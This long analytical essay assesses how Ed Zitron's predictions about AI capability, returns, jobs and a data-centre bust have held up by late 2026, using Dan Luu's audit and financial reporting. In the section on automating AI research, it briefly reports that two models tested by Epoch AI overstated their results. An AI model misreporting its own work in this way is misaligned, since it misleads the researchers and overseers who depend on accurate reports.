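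Companies are already selling agents to the public. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's accounts. On 2 December OpenAI made them available to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reported Mark Zuckerberg's claim that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how often the agents do what people ask.

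Zitron has changed his position somewhat. In November 2025 he told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment that the models "aren't getting better" and that people were seeing "pretty much what they're always gonna be like", a claim that Luu disputes in his audit. By August 2026 Zitron conceded that LLMs could do "more" than before and could usefully speed up small units of work. He had spent half an hour using one to debug an add-on for his son's copy of Minecraft, and had used another to install a modification, which partly worked but broke other things. He still wouldn't trust a model with anything critical, and he linked to a report of an agent accidentally deleting a security researcher's emails. His caution about reliability is reasonable, but his concession about small units of work doesn't extend to programming jobs that would take an engineer a full day.

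### The vibe-coding challenge

In the guide, Zitron challenged readers to show him a vibe-coded company, meaning a "fully-functional, secure, and useful app made entirely by someone who cannot code". He said they would fail because it wasn't possible.

It is unclear whether anyone has succeeded. One candidate is Spawn, an app that lets people make games by chatting with a character. Willison relays an insider's account that a swarm of agents now develops Spawn autonomously, using over $3 million worth of tokens a month, about 30 times the company's payroll. If this is accurate, software can now be built with very little human coding. But the account doesn't show that the people behind Spawn can't code, and few amateurs could afford to copy them.

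Security may be the hardest part of the challenge for someone who can't read code. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes making a social app for live music mostly with an agent. The agent reports that a feature is finished, he clicks around until he finds something broken, the agent fixes it, and he starts again. A person who can't code could do the same, but clicking around is unlikely to reveal that strangers can read users' private messages.

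Expertise seems to matter in other fields too. O'Reilly cites a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. They brainstormed as well as the experts, but those whose skills were furthest from the task did 13% worse when carrying it out. This gives Zitron's doubts about amateurs some support, but not enough to justify his claim that vibe coding "will not work".

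### Mathematics and other research

Zitron answered the claim that AI would do scientific research with "No it won't". He cited an article on the limits of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs. Its author concluded that LLMs were insufficient for science but could contribute to it, and Zitron mocked him for making that distinction.

The author's caution was justified, and Zitron was wrong about mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows manageably with the size of the grid, and the proofs establish that the number needed for the permanent does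 not. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that on 4 December OpenAI published six papers in which one of its internal models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Some other results involved more human direction. For example, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. But models have now produced new mathematics that experts consider important, and that counts as research on any sensible reading of Zitron's prediction.

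Mathematics suits LLMs because a computer can check a proof, so a model can make many mistakes on the way to a correct result. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the main Poincaré result have versions in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport argues that nearly all the past year's breakthroughs were in code and mathematics, which have highly structured languages and plenty of specialised training data.

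Models do much worse at summarising medical evidence. In a September 2026 update to *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), researchers tested models against the conclusions of 185 recent medical reviews. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 44% for the accuracy of its statements and 45% for its coverage of the reviews' conclusions. Its combined score was 0.411, up from 0.337 for the best model when the benchmark first appeared.

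Zitron also dismissed the idea that AI could take over research on AI itself. He refused to go through the *AI 2027* scenario line by line, and wrote of its self-teaching agent that "nobody has done it, nobody will do it". He quoted with approval Sarah Lyons, who compared the scenario's evidence to the "spectral evidence" of the Salem witch trials. The scenario is an extrapolation, but so is his claim that nobody will ever build such an agent.

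In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it benefits when people believe progress is rapid.

Outside tests have had less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering,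 but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Nobody has yet built the agent that *AI 2027* describes. But models already do much of the engineering that AI research requires, and Zitron has given no good reason to think they will never do the rest.

### Returns and jobs

A tool can work well without making the company that buys it more profitable. The company may pass its savings on to customers, spend them on tokens or lose the saved time to checking the output. Zitron tended to treat whether a tool works and whether it raises profits as the same question. He took the MIT report's finding that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI as proof that the technology itself didn't work.

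The report came from NANDA, an MIT project on AI agents. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objected that the report gave no data for the 95% figure and disclosed little about the people interviewed. Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, traced the figure to a chart of custom AI tools. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that had never run a pilot. About a quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded.

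Success also required a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a project that broke even counted as a failure. Wiblin thinks the 5% came from 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. The figure leaves out ordinary chatbots, which staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used for work.

Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) attributed the failures to a "learning gap", meaning that people didn't know how to use the tools. Zitron replied that the report blamed tools that couldn't adapt or remember, and the passages he quotes support him. But that conclusion also suited the report's authors, who were all working on AI agents and recommended agents as the solution. Romero's *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (2025) notes that two months later, a Wharton report concluded that 75% of businesses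 were already seeing positive returns. Such different results suggest that neither headline figure is a safe basis for an argument.

Better evidence for Zitron's case comes from 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before. The models had improved a great deal in the meantime, so the share should have risen if better tools quickly made companies more profitable. The 37% is far above NANDA's 5%, but McKinsey used a less demanding measure.

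His claim about jobs has also held up so far. *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that, by Goldman Sachs's count, companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That total, about 5,000 a month, is far short of the millions that Zitron would count as replacement at scale. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, as Zitron suspected of those that had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. These figures are less informative about his claim that AI is not replacing young coders, because a company can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off.

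## Whether data centre spending ends in a bust, and how his record was scored

If AI brings its customers less profit than they hope, they may not buy enough of it to pay for the data centres now being built. Optimists argue that surplus data centres would still be useful to somebody, even if the people who paid for them lost their money. They compare them to the fibre-optic cable that American telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. The companies laid far more than anyone needed and many of them went bankrupt, but the cable later carried high-speed internet traffic.

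### The comparison with fibre

In his August 2025 guide, Zitron accepted the history of telecoms overbuilding but rejected the comparison with GPUs. He quoted a 2002 article that put telecoms companies' spending at more than $500 billion in five years and estimated that customers were using no more than 2% of North America's long-distance capacity. He argued that GPUs were different because they lose their value, suit fewer tasks than cable does, and belong mostly to companies that would survive a crash. They were also already cheap, he said, at about $3,000 for a used A100 (an older Nvidia chip) or as little as $1 an hour to rent, yet nobody had found anything new to do with them.

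The loss of value is his strongest point. Fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Someone who bought the campus cheaply ten years later would probably have to replace most of that equipment. The other third pays for the property and its power supply, which, like fibre, should last much longer.

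Zitron's point about ownership has weakened. Bankrupt telecoms companies had to sell their networks cheaply, and a company like Microsoft would not, but the builders now rely more on other people's money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent more than $400 billion on capex in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. So they increasingly rent from developers, who borrow to build, or share projects with outside investors. Some of those developers could fail and have to sell, which would hurt their lenders but make the boom more like the fibre boom than Zitron allowed.

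The US Federal Reserve makes a similar comparison in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, an article for the Chinese news site Yicai, the Fed thinks that AI investment may soon outpace the telecoms boom of the 1990s, and that until this year strong cash flow limited how much the largest companies had to borrow.

### Whether the chips are idle

Zitron predicted that GPUs would end up in warehouses because nobody had a use for them. There is little sign of this so far. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023 but still very fast.

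Sales alone don't prove that anyone is using the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that access to electricity and suitable sites now limits the expansion of AI as much as the chips do, so some chips may be waiting for power. That wouldn't bear out Zitron's prediction, which was that AI would have too few uses. Prices are better evidence, and Anthropic has been paying a large premium for computing power on short contracts, which it would not do if others had that computing power lying idle.

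Zitron was also too quick to conclude that cheap chips had no undiscovered uses. The coding agents of 2026 run on the same kind of hardware, and they became popular because the models improved. Cheaper chips alone would not have achieved that. GPUs may have narrow uses, as he argued, but this matters little while demand for one of those uses is growing so quickly.

Old chips, however, may lose value. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI attributes much of the growth in the world's capacity to run agents to newer chips. If new chips do this work much better, the old ones will be worth less whenever supply catches up with demand. Zitron set no date for his prediction about warehouses, so it could still come true after a crash.

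### The $4.6 trillion of obligations

Zitron now puts more weight on debt than on idle chips. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, published on 1 December, Zitron (2026) argues that nine companies have made commitments worth just over $4.6 trillion, and that the cloud companies can meet theirs only if OpenAI and Anthropic keep paying. He cites Bloomberg figures that put Microsoft's AI revenue for its last financial year at around $34 billion, including $24.1 billion from OpenAI. Microsoft's capital spending that year was about $115 billion.

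Most of the $4.6 trillion comes from the Fed's report. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed looked at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. These seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion in leases that had not started yet and had taken on more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. A take-or-pay contract requires a buyer to pay for what it ordered even if it no longer wants it. A company that gives a residual value guarantee promises to make up the difference if a building or a batch of chips is worth less than an agreed sum when a lease ends.

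Zitron adds to this about $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend and $718 billion that OpenAI owes to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. His arithmetic is right, but the total overstates what the companies could lose.

Much of it counts the same money twice. Suppose OpenAI agrees to pay Microsoft $100 for computing, and Microsoft agrees to pay a developer $80 for the building. Zitron's method gives $180 of obligations. But Microsoft can pay the developer out of OpenAI's $100, so the two companies together owe only $80 to anyone else. All of OpenAI's $718 billion is of this kind, because the three companies that will receive it are among the Fed's seven. At least $276.2 billion of Anthropic's total is too, because Anthropic owes it to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

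| Who has made the promises | Amount in Zitron's sum | Part owed to others in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed's seven companies | over $3 trillion | unknown |
| Anthropic | $895 billion | at least $276 billion |
| OpenAI | $718 billion | $718 billion |
| Total | about $4.6 trillion | at least $994 billion |

Without these amounts, the nine companies owe outsiders about $3.6 trillion. The true figure is probably lower, since Nvidia and Broadcom sell chips to the other companies on the Fed's list. Some commitments may also be counted twice. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, describes how Google has backed Anthropic's leases on data centres in Kentucky. The sum counts the same debt twice if it includes both Anthropic's rent and Google's promise to cover it.

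The $3 trillion is a maximum. The Fed adds up payments due over many years at their full value and warns that the total is "not directly comparable" with debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, recalculated the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Guarantees for other companies made up only about 4% of that, or about 7% after including one that Nvidia signed in August. The rest was the companies' own leases and orders, including Alphabet's contracts for content. A company that signs a ten-year lease gets to use the building for ten years, so the rent is wasted only if the company has no work to do there.

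But Zitron is right about the dependence on two customers. If OpenAI stopped paying Microsoft in the example, Microsoft would still owe the developer $80. The Fed also warns that the largest companies might have to absorb losses in a downturn, and that their exposure may be much greater than their balance sheets show. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers and related borrowers. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said that the lack of transparency could make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

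Suppliers are also financing their own customers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that pay for chips Anthropic rents. The 9% interest accumulates, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay it in cash for now. Such financing makes demand look healthy until the customer has to repay.

Anthropic looks able to meet its computing commitments in the short term, but its ability to do so later is much less certain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives slightly higher figures than Zitron, from an amended filing. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026 and about half by the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, and it has enough cash to cover the first year's payments almost twice over.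 But as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out, more than $435 billion of the total cannot be cancelled, while Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic needs to keep growing for years to meet its commitments, and nobody can know whether it will.

### The share price fall and Anthropic's listing

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters attributed the sell-off to investors' worries about the financing of AI, the returns on it and the possibility that the Democrats' midterm victory might slow data centre construction. Chip makers' shares did worse, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

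Two weeks after the November sell-off, Anthropic went public in the largest share offering on record, worth about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December. Investors were still willing to put enormous sums into AI, but they also do this near the top of a bubble, so the listing doesn't show that the money will earn a return.

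Share prices alone are a poor test of Zitron's forecast. He predicted that the spending would turn out to be wasted, so a bust should show up in the spending. A reasonable definition of a bust would require the largest companies to cut their combined capex substantially for a year or more, and their landlords or lenders to suffer heavy losses as a result. The telecoms bust met both conditions, but the AI boom has so far met neither, since capex is on course to double in 2026. A fall in share prices could still help cause a bust by making it harder for developers and AI companies to raise money.

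Some people who reject Zitron's view of the technology also expect a crash. In Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, published at the start of the year, managing editor Jasper Jackson wrote that he hated to agree with Zitron but thought a crash "highly likely". He noted that OpenAI was seeking a valuation about 40 times its annualized revenue. He also cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing they were expected to use, and would fall $800 billion short. But he wrote that AI itself was not a bubble, and a colleague predicted in the same article that OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations would keep soaring.

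The colleague was right about Anthropic. Its price on 4 December was about 32 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. That multiple is lower than OpenAI's a year earlier, but justifying it would still take years of rapid growth. Jackson's argument is more persuasive than Zitron's because it doesn't depend on AI being useless. Investors can lose money on a useful technology if they pay too much or if its revenue arrives too late to repay their loans.

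### How Luu scored the predictions

When someone once asked Zitron to guess when the bubble would pop, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026". Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, reproduces the exchange from Dan Luu's audit. The quarter ended on 30 June, and on 20 November Zitron (2026) wrote in *Premium: Bursting Bubbles* that "the bubble is yet to burst", so the forecast failed by his own account. Luu also quotes him as saying that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his prediction. Luu notes that Zitron made fewer dated forecasts afterwards.

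Luu found that Zitron's resolved predictions were generally wrong, and often wrong by a wide margin:

- Zitron thought Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, was dying and could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion. It sold for $60 billion.
- He called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot "so unrealistic" that its chief executive should be fired for it. Gemini reached 750 million.
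- In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning was as bad as his results. Zitron based his claim about Meta on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, although most other estimates and Meta's own figures contradicted it. His claims can also conflict with each other. He argued that Google was so desperate for growth that it would force AI into everything, but a company doing that could easily have reached 500 million users.

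Luu is open about the audit's weaknesses. He began it after seeing a Reddit post that attacked Zitron's record, because he couldn't tell whether its author had chosen the predictions fairly. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped the predictions he thought ChatGPT had misread and the untestable ones. He wrote the audit on four hours' sleep and expected it to contain several errors. He corrected at least one after publication, when a reader pointed out that a prediction he had linked to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

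This method is enough to show that Zitron has made many confident mistakes, but not how often he is wrong. A chatbot may pick the most striking predictions, which are also the riskiest. Luu also left out most of Zitron's claims about the present, including the correct one that no company selling mainly AI models was profitable in 2025.

Luu's most debatable omission is Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. Critics had called it a failure because OpenAI survived, but Luu said they had misread it. He also refused to count it as a success, because any company that spends more than it earns must raise money or close. He illustrated this with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecaster's stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 99% sure scores 0.0001 if right and about 0.98 if wrong. A safe prediction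 improves a forecaster's score by almost nothing, while one confident mistake makes it much worse. Zitron doesn't give probabilities, so Luu could not calculate a score for him.

Including the prediction would probably not have helped Zitron. The informative part of his July 2024 essay was his doubt that OpenAI could complete several enormous funding rounds, but the company raised record amounts over the next two years.

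### Whether he is early or wrong

Zitron's defenders often reply that he is only early, which is a fair defence of some predictions but not others. A crash in 2027 would show that he had noticed a real weakness in the finances, even though he got the date wrong. But no later event could make it true that models stopped improving in 2024. Luu adds that if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, people would still have the models they had built.

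He compares Zitron with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that India could not feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's harvests then grew enormously, but Ehrlich said in 2015 that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". The comparison is harsh, because Ehrlich had five decades to be proven right and the AI boom is only a few years old, but it is a fair warning about forecasts that their author can always postpone.

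Zitron complains in *Bursting Bubbles* that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong", which he regards as pressure to give in. He has a point, because a warning about risky loans can be useful before anyone knows when the borrowers will fail. But it has to identify which borrowers are in danger and why. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* does this much better than his earlier claims that the technology didn't work.

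Kelsey Piper criticises this choice of target in *The Argument*. In the passage that Pixel Envy quotes, she contrasts Zitron's "radical skepticism" with a principled kind that would concentrate on the weakest links in the companies' case for investment. Doubting many links can be reasonable, since an investment that pays off only if five things all go well, each with an 80% chance, has only a 33% chance overall. A critic could stop at that argument, but Zitron tends to insist that nearly every link is already broken, so his opponents can refute him on one after another without addressing his best argument.

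Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, thinks Piper was wrong to call Zitron a sceptic at all, because a sceptic asks questions in good faith and learns from the answers, while Zitron is now "much closer to conspiracy thinking". Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, also criticises the press for treating Zitron as the leading critic of AI when there are more careful ones. "Conspiracy thinking" is too strong for an argument about debt that the Fed partly shares. The phrase is more understandable when Zitron attributes favourable coverage of AI to journalists' cowardice and their wish to befriend executives.

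Zitron has said little about his mistakes. Heer reports that when *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, Zitron replied that he had learned a lot in those two years. In the same interview, he guessed that LLMs would probably be a $30 billion-a-year industry without the "insane financialization". Anthropic alone took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

In *Bursting Bubbles* he argues that people have overstated both the returns on AI and what it can do. But he concedes that boosters are right to call LLMs a dangerous new tool for the average cybercriminal, and he blames the media for helping AI companies raise the money to build these models. A model that makes an ordinary criminal more dangerous is doing skilled technical work, which is hard to reconcile with his claim in the guide that agents "don't work at all".
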